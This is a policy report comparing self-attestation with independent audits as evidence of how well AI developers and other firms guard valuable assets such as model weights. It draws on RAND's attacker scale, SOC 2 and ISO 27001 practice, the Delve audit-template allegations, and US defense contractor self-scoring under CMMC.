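# Self-attestation and independent audit of AI developers' security

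## What is checked, who checks it, and against which attackers

Companies that train the most capable AI models tell customers, governments and the public that they protect those models from theft. Often their word is the only evidence. A self-attestation is a company's formal statement that it meets a security requirement, made without an outside check. In an independent audit, an outside party examines the company's claims or practices against stated criteria and writes a report. American hospitals, chemical plants, card processors and defense contractors have worked under one or the other for years, and much of the evidence on how reliable each is comes from their experience.

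Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading AI developers' security claims are true. Openness alone would not solve this, because many of the details should stay confidential to avoid helping attackers, and the rest require expertise to interpret. Outsiders must therefore either rely on someone to check the claims on their behalf or take the company's word.

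### Model weights

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces.

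*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the finished weights avoids that expense, along with the data collection and research behind it, and needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. These are 2024 prices, but the size of the gap between training and running costs makes a copy worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen training method helps only a thief who also has chips, data and engineers, whereas a weight file works at once.

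Theft of a model's weights could harm the public as well as the company. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and much of that training is stored in the weights. A thief could remove these safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). The developer also can't monitor how people use a stolen copy, because it runs on someone else's machines.

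Stealing a model's weights means copying them, so the owner still has the original and may not notice that anything was taken. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, noted when covering RAND's work that a skilled intruder can enter, take the weights and leave without altering the file. RAND adds that most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before being discovered. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the great majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. The size of the weights helps the defender somewhat, because a leading model's weights run to terabytes and a company can watch for an outflow of that much data, or limit it.

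RAND counted at least one publicly known case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked irretrievably, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. This short list is mildly reassuring at best, because it would not include thefts that nobody noticed. A company therefore cannot prove that its defenses work by pointing to a history with no known thefts.

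### The ladder of checks

Outsiders therefore need other evidence, and several kinds are available. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares how American regulators and industry bodies verify security in fields such as nuclear power, health care and payment cards. These verification methods and the commercial audits that technology companies already buy can be roughly ranked.

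| Check | Who does the work | Who usually pays | What results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The company's own staff | The company | A signed statement or completed questionnaire |
| SOC 2 | An outside accounting firm | The company | An accountant's report on the company's safeguards |
| ISO 27001 | A certification body | The company | A certificate |
| Government authorization (FedRAMP) | An outside assessor examines; officials decide | The company pays the assessor; the government pays for its own review | Permission for federal agencies to use the service |
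| Red-team test | Hired attackers, or a government team | The company, or the government for its own team | A report, usually private, on how far the attackers got and who noticed |
| Government inspection | Government inspectors | The government, sometimes through fees on the industry | Findings, which can lead to orders or penalties |

SOC 2 reports follow criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing an organization's information security, and FedRAMP is the US government's program for authorizing cloud services for federal use. A red-team test is an authorized attack on a live organization to see whether the attackers can break in and whether anyone notices. A penetration test is narrower and often targets a single system.

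The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends drawing on SOC 2 and ISO 27001 in its *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices, and suggests independent audits even where no law requires them. The brief lists penetration tests and red teaming separately, as ways to find weaknesses before an attacker does. These recommendations are voluntary, and the Forum notes that they may not suit every firm.

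The rungs of the ladder are only loosely ordered by strictness. A company can hire a red team but put its most sensitive servers off limits, and a government inspector may look only at paperwork. Still, there is decent evidence that moving beyond self-assessment, the bottom rung, matters. In the early years of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the health department relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess themselves. Mitch and colleagues report that when the department began auditing a sample of them, it found widespread noncompliance, and many organizations lacked basic protections for electronic records.

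An outside check can also fail. The payment card industry requires merchants to pass automated scans for security holes. Researchers who tested the scanners found that some missed known vulnerabilities, so businesses with serious unrepaired weaknesses still received certificates. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which arrangement produces the best security, because too little public data exists on how the regulated organizations fared.

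On nearly every rung in the table, the company being examined pays some or all of the bill, which gives the examiner a reason to keep it happy. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors depend less on the companies they audit.

### Three questions an examiner can answer

An examiner can ask three questions about a safeguard, or control, such as two-step login on every account that can reach the weights. The first is whether the control exists, which the examiner can settle by looking at the settings one afternoon. The second is whether it operated over a period, which takes longer to check. The examiner might draw a sample of logins from the past six months and look for exceptions, such as an account that skipped the second step or still worked after its owner had left. The third is whether the control would stop a given attacker, who might trick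 an employee into approving the login or avoid the login by bribing an engineer.

Control presence, which covers both existence and operation, is the finding that a safeguard is there and worked as described. Resistance is how well the defense holds against an attacker of a given skill and budget. An examiner can establish control presence one safeguard at a time, but resistance depends on the whole defense, so every control can be present while resistance is low. RAND gives the example of a company whose security is comprehensive except that a second, less protected copy of the weights exists somewhere on its network. A thief could take that copy even if an examiner had correctly verified every control around the first. Strength in one area also does not make up for weakness in another, so money spent on hardening software does not protect a company against a bribed employee or a break-in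 at the data center.

The example also shows why an audit's scope matters, meaning the systems, sites and dates it covers. If the stray copy sits on a server outside the scope, the auditor will not have checked it. Examinations also differ in assurance, which is how much confidence they give in their conclusions. An examiner who accepts the company's list of servers provides less assurance than one who searches the network for servers missing from the list, even if both write the same sentence in their reports.

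SOC 2 and ISO 27001 mainly check whether security controls are present. A red-team test gives direct evidence of whether those controls resist attack, but only by attackers about as capable as the testers. If a small team spends two months and fails to reach the model weights, that is evidence that the controls can hold off similar teams, but a foreign intelligence service might bring hundreds of people and stay for years.

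### RAND's attackers and security levels

No one can therefore say whether a system's security would hold until someone specifies the attacker. Most people in this field do so using the scale from RAND's 2024 report. It sorts attacking operations into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with the security level, SL1 to SL5, that a system needs to withstand it.

| Attacker | Typical cases | Size of one operation | Matching level |
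|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks by better ones | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely stop most such efforts |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | SL3: can likely stop syndicates or insiders |
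| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level services | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | 100 people from varied professions, one year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4: can likely stop most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that those states rank highest | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

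The largest budget is a million times the smallest. RAND treats the categories as thresholds on a continuum, each including the abilities of those below it. It defines each category by the attacker's resources, and the label is only an illustration. State-level attackers fall in OC4 and OC5. The dollar figures probably make them look weaker than they are, because a state can reuse tools and access it has already paid for, so it gets far more out of $10 million than a newcomer would.

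As worded in the right-hand column, SL4 means stopping most standard state operations, and RAND estimates that the top countries can each mount more than 100 of those a year. If, for illustration, a defense defeats nine in ten attempts and a state makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The wording for SL5 is weaker still, covering only what someone could plausibly claim.

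RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 experts and a catalog of 38 ways to get at model weights, most of which attackers had already used somewhere. The experts estimated which attackers could use each one, and RAND assigned safeguards to levels based on those estimates. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 safeguards were sufficient against everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. It offered its lists of safeguards as guidance for security teams and said they were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A company that describes itself as "at SL3" is therefore comparing its security with RAND's lists, not reporting that it passed a RAND examination.

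Nobody has replaced the scale since. In July 2026, the RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to research know-how and reprinted the 2024 definitions of attackers and levels unchanged. The report relabels the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to distinguish them from a new set for know-how. Other groups have been working on the top level. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an effort to develop a standard that covers cyber, physical, insider and supply-chain security.

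Developers also use this vocabulary, though somewhat loosely. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind promises to protect certain models at a level "generally aligned with RAND SL 2". The company explains in a footnote that it means RAND's goals and principles rather than its benchmarks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls the qualifier vague. The promise indicates which attacker the company has in mind, but it gives an examiner no list of safeguards to look for and no test that the company could fail.

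A promise like that leaves open what outside checking adds to a company's word, and how much of what it adds still holds against a state attacker.

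## SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and the Delve reports of 2026

Business customers usually ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate rather than rely on its own claims about security, and several leading AI developers hold one or both. No American law requires a SOC 2 report, but Pierce (2026) notes in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* that banks, health companies and large enterprises often insist on one before sharing data. Pierce performs these examinations for an accounting firm, so the guide describes the process from the examiner's side.

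### How a SOC 2 examination runs

The company and a licensed accounting firm first agree on the scope and on which of the AICPA's five categories the report will cover. Security is required, while availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and accurately) are optional.

Managers write a description of the system and list its controls, which they are largely free to choose because AICPA's criteria set goals without prescribing how to meet them. For example, criterion CC6.2 requires a company to authorize users before giving them credentials and to remove the credentials when the authorization ends. One company might have managers approve each request by ticket, while another might tie its login system to its personnel records. Both can meet the criterion, so two valid reports can look quite different.

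Pierce recommends that newcomers pay for a readiness assessment and expects them to then spend one to three months closing the gaps. In the examination that follows, the auditor asks for complete lists, such as every new hire or every software change in the period, and checks a sample from each for evidence that the control worked. Managers sign an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls met the criteria, and the auditor gives an opinion on both claims.

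A Type I report covers whether suitable controls were in place on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated over a period, typically three to twelve months. The AICPA allows a three-month Type II, but Pierce doubts that it is worth much more than a Type I and recommends at least six months.

The auditor's opinion separates a SOC 2 report from self-attestation. Pierce recalls reading a document that a client's software supplier had written itself and passed off as its SOC 2 report. It contained a management assertion, a polished system description and a list of controls, but no opinion from an accounting firm.

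### What the opinion covers

*Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a table on the US Labor Department's website, says that the auditor of a Type II report gives an opinion on whether the description fairly presents the system and whether the controls were suitably designed and operated effectively. The auditor judges the controls' design and operation by whether the company met its "service commitments and system requirements" under AICPA's criteria. Those commitments are the company's own promises to its customers, so a company that never promised to keep out a foreign intelligence service can receive a clean opinion without anyone checking whether it could do so.

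The auditor's opinion also states a degree of confidence, called reasonable assurance. In a comment on audit standards, the Center for Audit Quality, an American auditors' association, defines this as "a high but not absolute level of assurance" (CAQ 2022). A SOC 2 opinion also uses the phrase to describe the company's controls. In the model opinion that Keiter's *What you need to know about the auditor opinion in SOC 2* prints for an invented company, the auditor concludes that the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company would keep its commitments. The auditor is therefore highly confident, but not certain, that the company has good defenses, and doesn't claim that they are perfect.

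Sampling accounts for part of the gap. Suppose a large company fails to disable the accounts of 2 percent of departing employees. A random sample of 25 departures will include none of those employees about 60 percent of the time (0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60), in which case the auditor will have nothing to report. That is tolerable for a customer who wants to know whether the company is generally well run, but not for keeping out an attacker, who needs only one working account.

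The auditor lists any failure in the report as an exception. Pierce gives a mock example in which 2 of 25 sampled former workers kept their access to production systems for 9 and 16 days after leaving, although the company's rule allowed one business day. Despite exceptions, the auditor can still give a clean opinion if the company met the criteria overall. The opinion is qualified if the company met the criteria except in some area, and adverse if it did not meet them. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence disclaims any opinion. Most opinions are clean, but many of those reports still list exceptions, so Pierce advises customers to read the test results as well as the opinion.

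Suppliers create another gap. A company that rents its computers from a cloud provider can choose the inclusive method, which brings the provider's relevant controls into the examination, or the carve-out method. Openlane's *Audit Principles and Concepts* explains that a carve-out report describes what the supplier does but leaves the supplier's controls outside the auditor's scope. An AI developer's report might then not cover who can enter the data center that holds its model weights. A careful customer would have to get the cloud provider's own SOC 2 report and check that the two reports together cover the relevant controls.

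A SOC 2 also usually covers a system that serves customers, not the whole company. The weights of an unreleased model may sit on a research cluster that has no customers, and a report on the developer's chat service need not cover that cluster. The public can't easily check what a SOC 2 covers, because the report is meant for readers who already know the system. The public version, SOC 3, omits the detailed controls and test results. *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, an AICPA podcast from the Journal of Accountancy, warned in April 2026 against treating SOC 2 as a badge, since a badge implies that every company has done the same things.

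### How ISO 27001 certification runs

A company seeking ISO 27001 certification first decides which part of its business the certificate will cover. It lists the risks to information in that part, decides which ones to reduce, and picks controls to reduce them. It then compares its picks with the 93 reference controls in Annex A of the standard's 2022 edition to see whether it has overlooked anything.

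The company then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and why, whether each is in place, and the reasons for leaving out any of the standard's 93 controls. Managers must also approve the remaining risks. The standard doesn't limit how much risk they may accept, so a company could assess the risk of a state stealing its weights, decide that preventing it would cost too much, document that decision and still qualify.

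An outside certification body audits the company in two stages. Its auditors first review the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for the second stage. They then interview staff, inspect records and sample controls to check whether the company does what its documents describe. They grade failures as major or minor nonconformities, and the company must correct the major ones before it is certified. The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system, and carry out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate.

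ISO writes the standard, but separate certification bodies issue the certificates. A national accreditor, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, checks the competence and impartiality of the bodies it accredits and observes some of their audits. Accreditation is voluntary in most places, and an unaccredited firm can issue a certificate that looks much the same, so customers have to check which accreditor's mark, if any, a certificate carries.

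An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company follows a process for finding and treating security risks, auditing itself and correcting its mistakes. There is a good case for certifying the process, since threats change and any fixed list of safeguards becomes outdated. But a company can follow the process properly and still have only modest defenses, if that is what its managers chose. ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to how an organization manages its AI systems.

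### Quarterly access reviews under both schemes

Suppose an AI developer requires that every three months, each team head review the list of people who can read the storage holding the weights and remove anyone who no longer needs access.

For a Type II report covering a year, a SOC 2 auditor would expect four reviews and might pick two to test. The auditor would ask for the list the team head used, the dated sign-off, and proof that the accounts marked for removal lost their access. The auditor should also check that the list was complete when it was exported from the system. If the team skipped a quarter, Pierce writes, that is an exception in the report, and a customer who reads the test results will find it.

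An ISO 27001 auditor would probably check the same control against the company's own policy. Annex A calls for reviews of access rights but sets no interval, so if the policy requires quarterly reviews, the auditor would ask for recent quarterly records. If a review was missing, the outcome would depend largely on whether the company had noticed, found out why and fixed the cause. The auditor might record a minor nonconformity. The customer would not see any of these details, only a certificate with a scope statement and no test results.

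Some weaknesses would escape both auditors. A team head who approves 200 names in a minute leaves the same signature as one who questions every name. The stray copy in RAND's example would have its own access list, which may never be reviewed. Reviewers also check only who ought to have access, which doesn't address an attacker who already holds a legitimate account. According to the records, an engineer bribed by a foreign intelligence service ought to have access, and an intruder using an engineer's stolen login appears on the list under the engineer's name. Regular reviews do reduce the number of accounts worth stealing, and Pierce reports that clients often find real problems through them.

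### The Delve affair

All of this assumes that the auditor did the testing. In 2026, a large set of leaked documents cast doubt on that assumption for one fast-growing part of the market.

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that prepares companies for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and other frameworks. Its lead investor, Insight Partners, credited it with more than 500 client companies in the announcement *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance*. In March 2026 an anonymous former client alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the company supplied clients with invented evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and passed the reports to accounting firms that signed them without checking.

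The documents had come to light the previous December, when an unknown sender emailed hundreds of Delve's clients to say that a spreadsheet linking to their draft audit reports was open to anyone on the internet. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed the exposure in a message to clients, which DeepDelver reproduces. He blamed human error, called the email's other claims false, and assured clients that there was "no impact to the validity of your audit report".

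DeepDelver and colleagues from other client companies then searched the leaked files and counted 494 SOC 2 drafts, 493 of which contained the same sentence about endpoint security software. That 99.8 percent share does not measure how alike the reports are, although some retellings cite it to call the 493 near-identical. The sentence also comes from the system description, which the client is supposed to provide. Clients who adopt a vendor's template wording there may be lazy, and the description may be wrong, but the shared wording alone does not show that an auditor skipped any work.

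The 259 Type II drafts are more damaging because the repeated text is in the auditor's own part. All 259 recorded that the auditor could not test the incident-response control because no security incidents had occurred, and all omitted the same word from that sentence. All 259 also recorded no significant changes in key staff and no departing customers. If each company had a 90 percent chance of keeping every customer for three months, the chance of all 259 doing so would be about one in 700 billion. Under the cyber insurance control, every draft gave a conclusion about incidents, which suggests that somebody pasted the wrong text once and it was copied into the rest through a template.

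DeepDelver adds that some drafts already contained the auditor's tests and conclusions while the client's name, signature and system description were still blank. An auditor cannot honestly reach a conclusion about a system that nobody has yet described. DeepDelver says other drafts contained random keystrokes, apparently typed by someone trying out a report generator.

Delve says that these were drafts and that its templates are only starting points. This defense would be reasonable if the auditors later replaced the default text with their own findings. DeepDelver responds by comparing one client's draft with its final report, which differed only by a digital signature, and asserts that the same is true of the other clients' reports. This assertion is harder to check than the leaked drafts because most final reports are confidential. Still, the drafts are hard to reconcile with an article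 in which Delve claimed that "no two audit reports are the same".

Auditors had to sign these reports. DeepDelver alleges that over the preceding six months nearly all of Delve's clients went through two firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO 27001. According to the post, Delve presented both firms as American, but they operated from India and used mailbox addresses. An auditor's location is not evidence of the quality of its work, though a false address would itself be deceptive. More seriously, DeepDelver alleges that the drafts already contained Accorp's license number, ready for signature. One draft with another firm's cover still carried Accorp's number.

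The prices are consistent with the allegation but don't prove it. Pierce puts the usual fee for a SOC 2 between $15,000 and more than $100,000. DeepDelver's company paid Delve $6,000 for a SOC 2, an ISO 27001 certificate and a penetration test, and DeepDelver says a director of Gradient later offered both audits for under $2,000. At $50 an hour, $2,000 would pay for 40 hours of work across the two audits.

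DeepDelver is an anonymous accuser with a grievance and something to lose. In the post, DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet when customers received false answers based on them. The admission makes the account of the product more believable, but the company's conduct also gives DeepDelver a reason to shift blame.

Since then Delve has conceded some points and disputed others. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university observatory, TechCrunch reported in April 2026 that Delve and the start-up investor Y Combinator had "parted ways", and that Delve was dropping substandard audit firms and offering clients free re-audits. Kaushik said that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. This is not an admission of fraud, and the claims that Delve fabricated evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions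 remain allegations. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action, which is unconfirmed. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable for them.

### The accountants' response

Members of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group had described the problem before DeepDelver's post. In the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, dated February 1, they complained that software vendors were steering clients to small accounting firms and pressing those firms to cut corners. One member described reports that matched except for the client's logo. These critics have an interest in the matter because they work for established audit firms that lose business to cheaper ones, but their description closely matches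 DeepDelver's.

Even when everyone is honest, the arrangement puts pressure on the accounting firm, because a vendor that sends it hundreds of clients can take them elsewhere if the firm finds too many faults. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox*, citing AICPA guidance of April 2026, names undue influence and self-interest as the usual threats to auditors' independence in such partnerships.

The main check on the accounting firms is peer review, in which other accountants inspect a firm's work. According to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), firms in its program must have a review every three years. A reviewer who checks only one file will probably not notice a template, since a single copy looks like an ordinary report. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that AICPA told reviewers in May to look harder at firms with signs of trouble, such as implausibly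 short timelines. For those firms, AICPA suggests comparing several engagements, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer should normally find that the work broke professional standards, and the firm may have to change its procedures or accept outside checks.

The AICPA's notice does not name Delve. Reviewers following the new instructions would probably catch a firm that signed hundreds of copies of one report, which is progress. But reviews are three years apart, so such a firm could sign many copies before anyone compared them.

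AICPA is also revising its rules. On February 26, before DeepDelver's post, its standards board proposed stronger requirements on evidence and risk assessment. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) reports that no final version existed by late August. In October AICPA published draft SOC 2 criteria, which would apply to examinations starting on or after December 31, 2027. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists the AI topics that the draft adds, including prompt manipulation, data poisoning and the management of training data. The list does not include theft of model weights, though the general criteria on access would still apply to weights within an audit's scope.

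### Do certified companies suffer fewer breaches?

Even honest audits could be a poor guide for customers if the companies that pass them are no harder to break into than others. There is little evidence on this, and most of it concerns schemes other than SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

Published figures on certified organizations are encouraging, but they don't show that certification prevents breaches. HITRUST, which runs a certification scheme popular in American health care, reported that 0.59 percent of the environments it had certified suffered a breach in 2024, but that figure includes no comparison with uncertified environments. The British government does make a comparison, reporting that organizations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, its basic security scheme, make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. But companies choose whether to seek certification, and those that do may already have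 had more careful managers and bigger security budgets, so they might have suffered fewer breaches even without a certificate.

Selection can also work the other way, because a company that holds valuable data has more reason to get certified and also attracts more attackers. Differences in detection can distort the comparison too. If certified companies suffered five breaches and noticed four, while similar uncertified companies suffered ten and noticed three, a researcher counting reported breaches would wrongly conclude that certification increases them.

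In *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018), Kwon and Johnson tried to correct for selection bias. They matched American hospitals that attested to meeting federal standards for electronic health records, which included a review of security risks, with similar hospitals that had not attested, and compared how breaches changed in each group. Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but the improvement did not continue in the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders. Matching can adjust only for differences that researchers can observe, and attestation is a weaker check than an outside audit, but the insider result is still discouraging for anyone worried that an engineer might be bribed.

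*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), by the economist Benjamin Edelman, found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were more likely to be rated untrustworthy than sites without one. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. It rated 5.4 percent of the sites with a seal as untrustworthy, against 2.5 percent of the others. The difference persisted when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites.

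Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the applicants it ought to keep out. A seal helps a dubious site much more than a famous retailer that shoppers already trust, and the dubious site can get one if the issuer barely checks. Sites carrying BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

Unlike a privacy seal, a SOC 2 report is something large customers demand from good and bad suppliers alike, so having one probably does not mark a company out as worse than its rivals. Its choice of auditor may, because a company with weak security has the most to gain from an auditor that will not look closely. A customer who only checks that a report exists can't tell how closely the auditor looked. DeepDelver found that many large customers never opened the report. Those who asked questions wanted to see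 the penetration test, which the company had paid for but never received.

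## US government suppliers that vouched for their own security

For years the US Defense Department relied on its suppliers' own accounts of their security before sending people to check. The results are the closest thing to a direct comparison between how companies rate their own security and what outsiders find.

The department buys from about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Many hold technical drawings or other "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but which the government restricts. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that since 2017 these companies have had to follow NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The standard's 110 requirements cover matters such as two-step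 login, staff training and monitoring.

### What assessors found

At first a contractor accepted the requirements by signing its contract, and the government seldom required anything more. A 2020 rule, published on GovInfo, made contractors score themselves and enter the result in a government database. A company starts at 110 and subtracts one, three or five points for each requirement it has not met. The lowest possible score is −203, according to Vivid Technical's *SPRS Score*. The rule required a recent score but set no minimum, so a company could report serious gaps and still win contracts.

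The rule also provided for deeper assessments by government staff. In its scoring method, DoD (2020) gave self-scores a "Low" confidence level because the company generates them itself.

Government assessors made about 300 of these visits over several years. An official, John Ellis, told an industry meeting that only 25 percent of the companies met all 110 requirements, Federal News Network reported. Because this is a pass-or-fail count, the other 75 percent includes companies that missed one minor requirement as well as those that missed fifty. Ellis extrapolated the figure to the whole industry, which is reasonable only if the companies visited were typical.

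The department's Inspector General found similar problems in smaller samples. Contractors' reports of 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018 prompted an audit, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), from the National Defense Industrial Association. The auditors picked 26 of 12,075 contractors, not at random, and could evaluate only nine. Those nine did not consistently use basic safeguards such as two-step login, and the military agencies that hired them had no process for checking, Inside Defense reported. In 2022 the Inspector General reviewed ten research contractors, and CSIS reports that all ten were violating the standard. Both samples are too small to estimate an industry-wide rate, but the findings are consistent.

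None of these checks measured how far the self-scores were inflated, and the government does not appear to have published an average gap between self-scores and audited scores. The clearest case is MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor. According to the Justice Department, the company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the score at −142, 246 points lower on a scale that spans 313 points. This is probably an extreme case, since it became public through a fraud suit. SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-171 Assessment* asserts that self-scores usually exceed audited ones, which is plausible, though SaltyCloud sells compliance software.

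Contractors have become less sure of their scores. MeriTalk (2026) reported that in a 2026 survey of 302 contractors, 65 percent were very confident that their self-score was accurate, down from 89 percent a year earlier. They may have checked their evidence more carefully because outside assessments were approaching. Over the same year, the average self-score rose from 33 to 51. A company with a score of 51 reports missing at least twelve requirements.

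### The CMMC program

The department responded to the 2019 audit with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It left the existing requirements largely unchanged and added ways to verify compliance, with stricter checks for more sensitive information.

| Level | Information held | Requirements | Assessor under the full plan | Assessor since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year | The company, every year |
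| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited outside firm every three years if the information is defense-related; otherwise the company | The company, every three years, with some government checks |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years | None; the level is on hold |

At every level, a company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. Level 3 adds 24 requirements aimed at "advanced persistent threats", meaning patient, well-funded intruders, many of whom work for states. The department reserved that level for its own assessors, so even the full plan would not have relied on private firms to judge defenses against state-level attackers.

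The program was to take effect in four yearly phases. Phase I began on November 10, 2025 and required only self-assessments. Phase II would have added assessments by the outside firms on November 10, 2026. Level 3 was to follow a year later, and full coverage in 2028. On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase II and told its buyers to remove the outside assessments from current solicitations. Contractors must still score themselves, and DoD CIO, the department's technology office, describes the program as paused in Phase I.

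Officials gave cost as the main reason. The Pentagon had estimated that a first Level 2 outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, of which roughly $31,000 would go to the assessor and most of the rest to preparation. The Small Business Administration put the total cost of complying as high as $594,000. CSIS points out that critics often confuse the cost of the assessment with the cost of the security itself, which contractors have been required to have since 2017. If both estimates are accurate, the assessor's fee is about 5 percent of the total and the whole assessment about 17 percent. A company that had truthfully reported full compliance would already have paid most of the rest.

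Companies that never needed Level 2 have a better case. CSIS reports that large contractors have been demanding Level 2 from small subcontractors that hold no controlled information, in case they receive some later. A new supplier may also have to pay for an assessment before winning a contract that would cover the cost.

The other worry was a shortage of assessors. By December 2025 there were 92 authorized firms and 633 certified assessors. GAO found that the department had no documented plan for a shortage and expected to manage one by waiving assessments, which could undermine the program if it happened often. The shortage had not yet arrived by February 2026. ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck* counted 125 certifications that month, when assessors could have completed 1,496. ISI, which sells help with certification, says the number was low because contractors weren't ready. That fits the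 government's 25 percent figure, although many companies may have been waiting for the deadline.

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended the pause on broader grounds, telling a conference in September that "compliance doesn't equal security" and that a check at one point in time cannot keep up with changing threats. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its review, over half of them in favor of the pause. Davies is right about the limits of compliance, but the objection applies at least as strongly to the self-assessments that remain, which use the same 110 requirements. Assessors had asked how anyone would now prove that contractors follow the rules, and Davies acknowledged that this question was unresolved.

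In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the Defense Department, argued against loosening the CMMC standard. The department's reform task force set out short- and medium-term steps for the program in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but outside assessments have not resumed.

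### The software attestation form

The White House stopped requiring self-assessment from software suppliers six months before the Pentagon fell back on it. The requirement grew out of a 2020 intrusion in which Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates to a network management program made by SolarWinds, a Texas company, and used it to enter several federal agencies.

President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order on cybersecurity. Two later memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required agencies to obtain a signed attestation before using certain software. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote a standard version, known as the Common Form, on which suppliers attested to practices such as protecting the systems on which they build software, tracking outside components and checking for known vulnerabilities. Suppliers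 ordinarily signed an attestation, but they could instead submit an assessment from an approved outside assessor, including those who work for FedRAMP.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered checks on those signed forms. CISA was to check every form for completeness and compare a sample with evidence from the suppliers, and officials could refer any that failed the checks to the Attorney General. President Trump withdrew these instructions that June, along with a plan to write the form into federal purchasing rules. *Software De-Simplified* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that many in the industry took the dropping of that plan as a sign that the administration disliked the form.

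OMB ended the mandate on January 23, 2026 with memo M-26-05. According to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), OMB called the old requirements "unproven and burdensome" and said they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. OMB also said they ignored insecure hardware and kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs.

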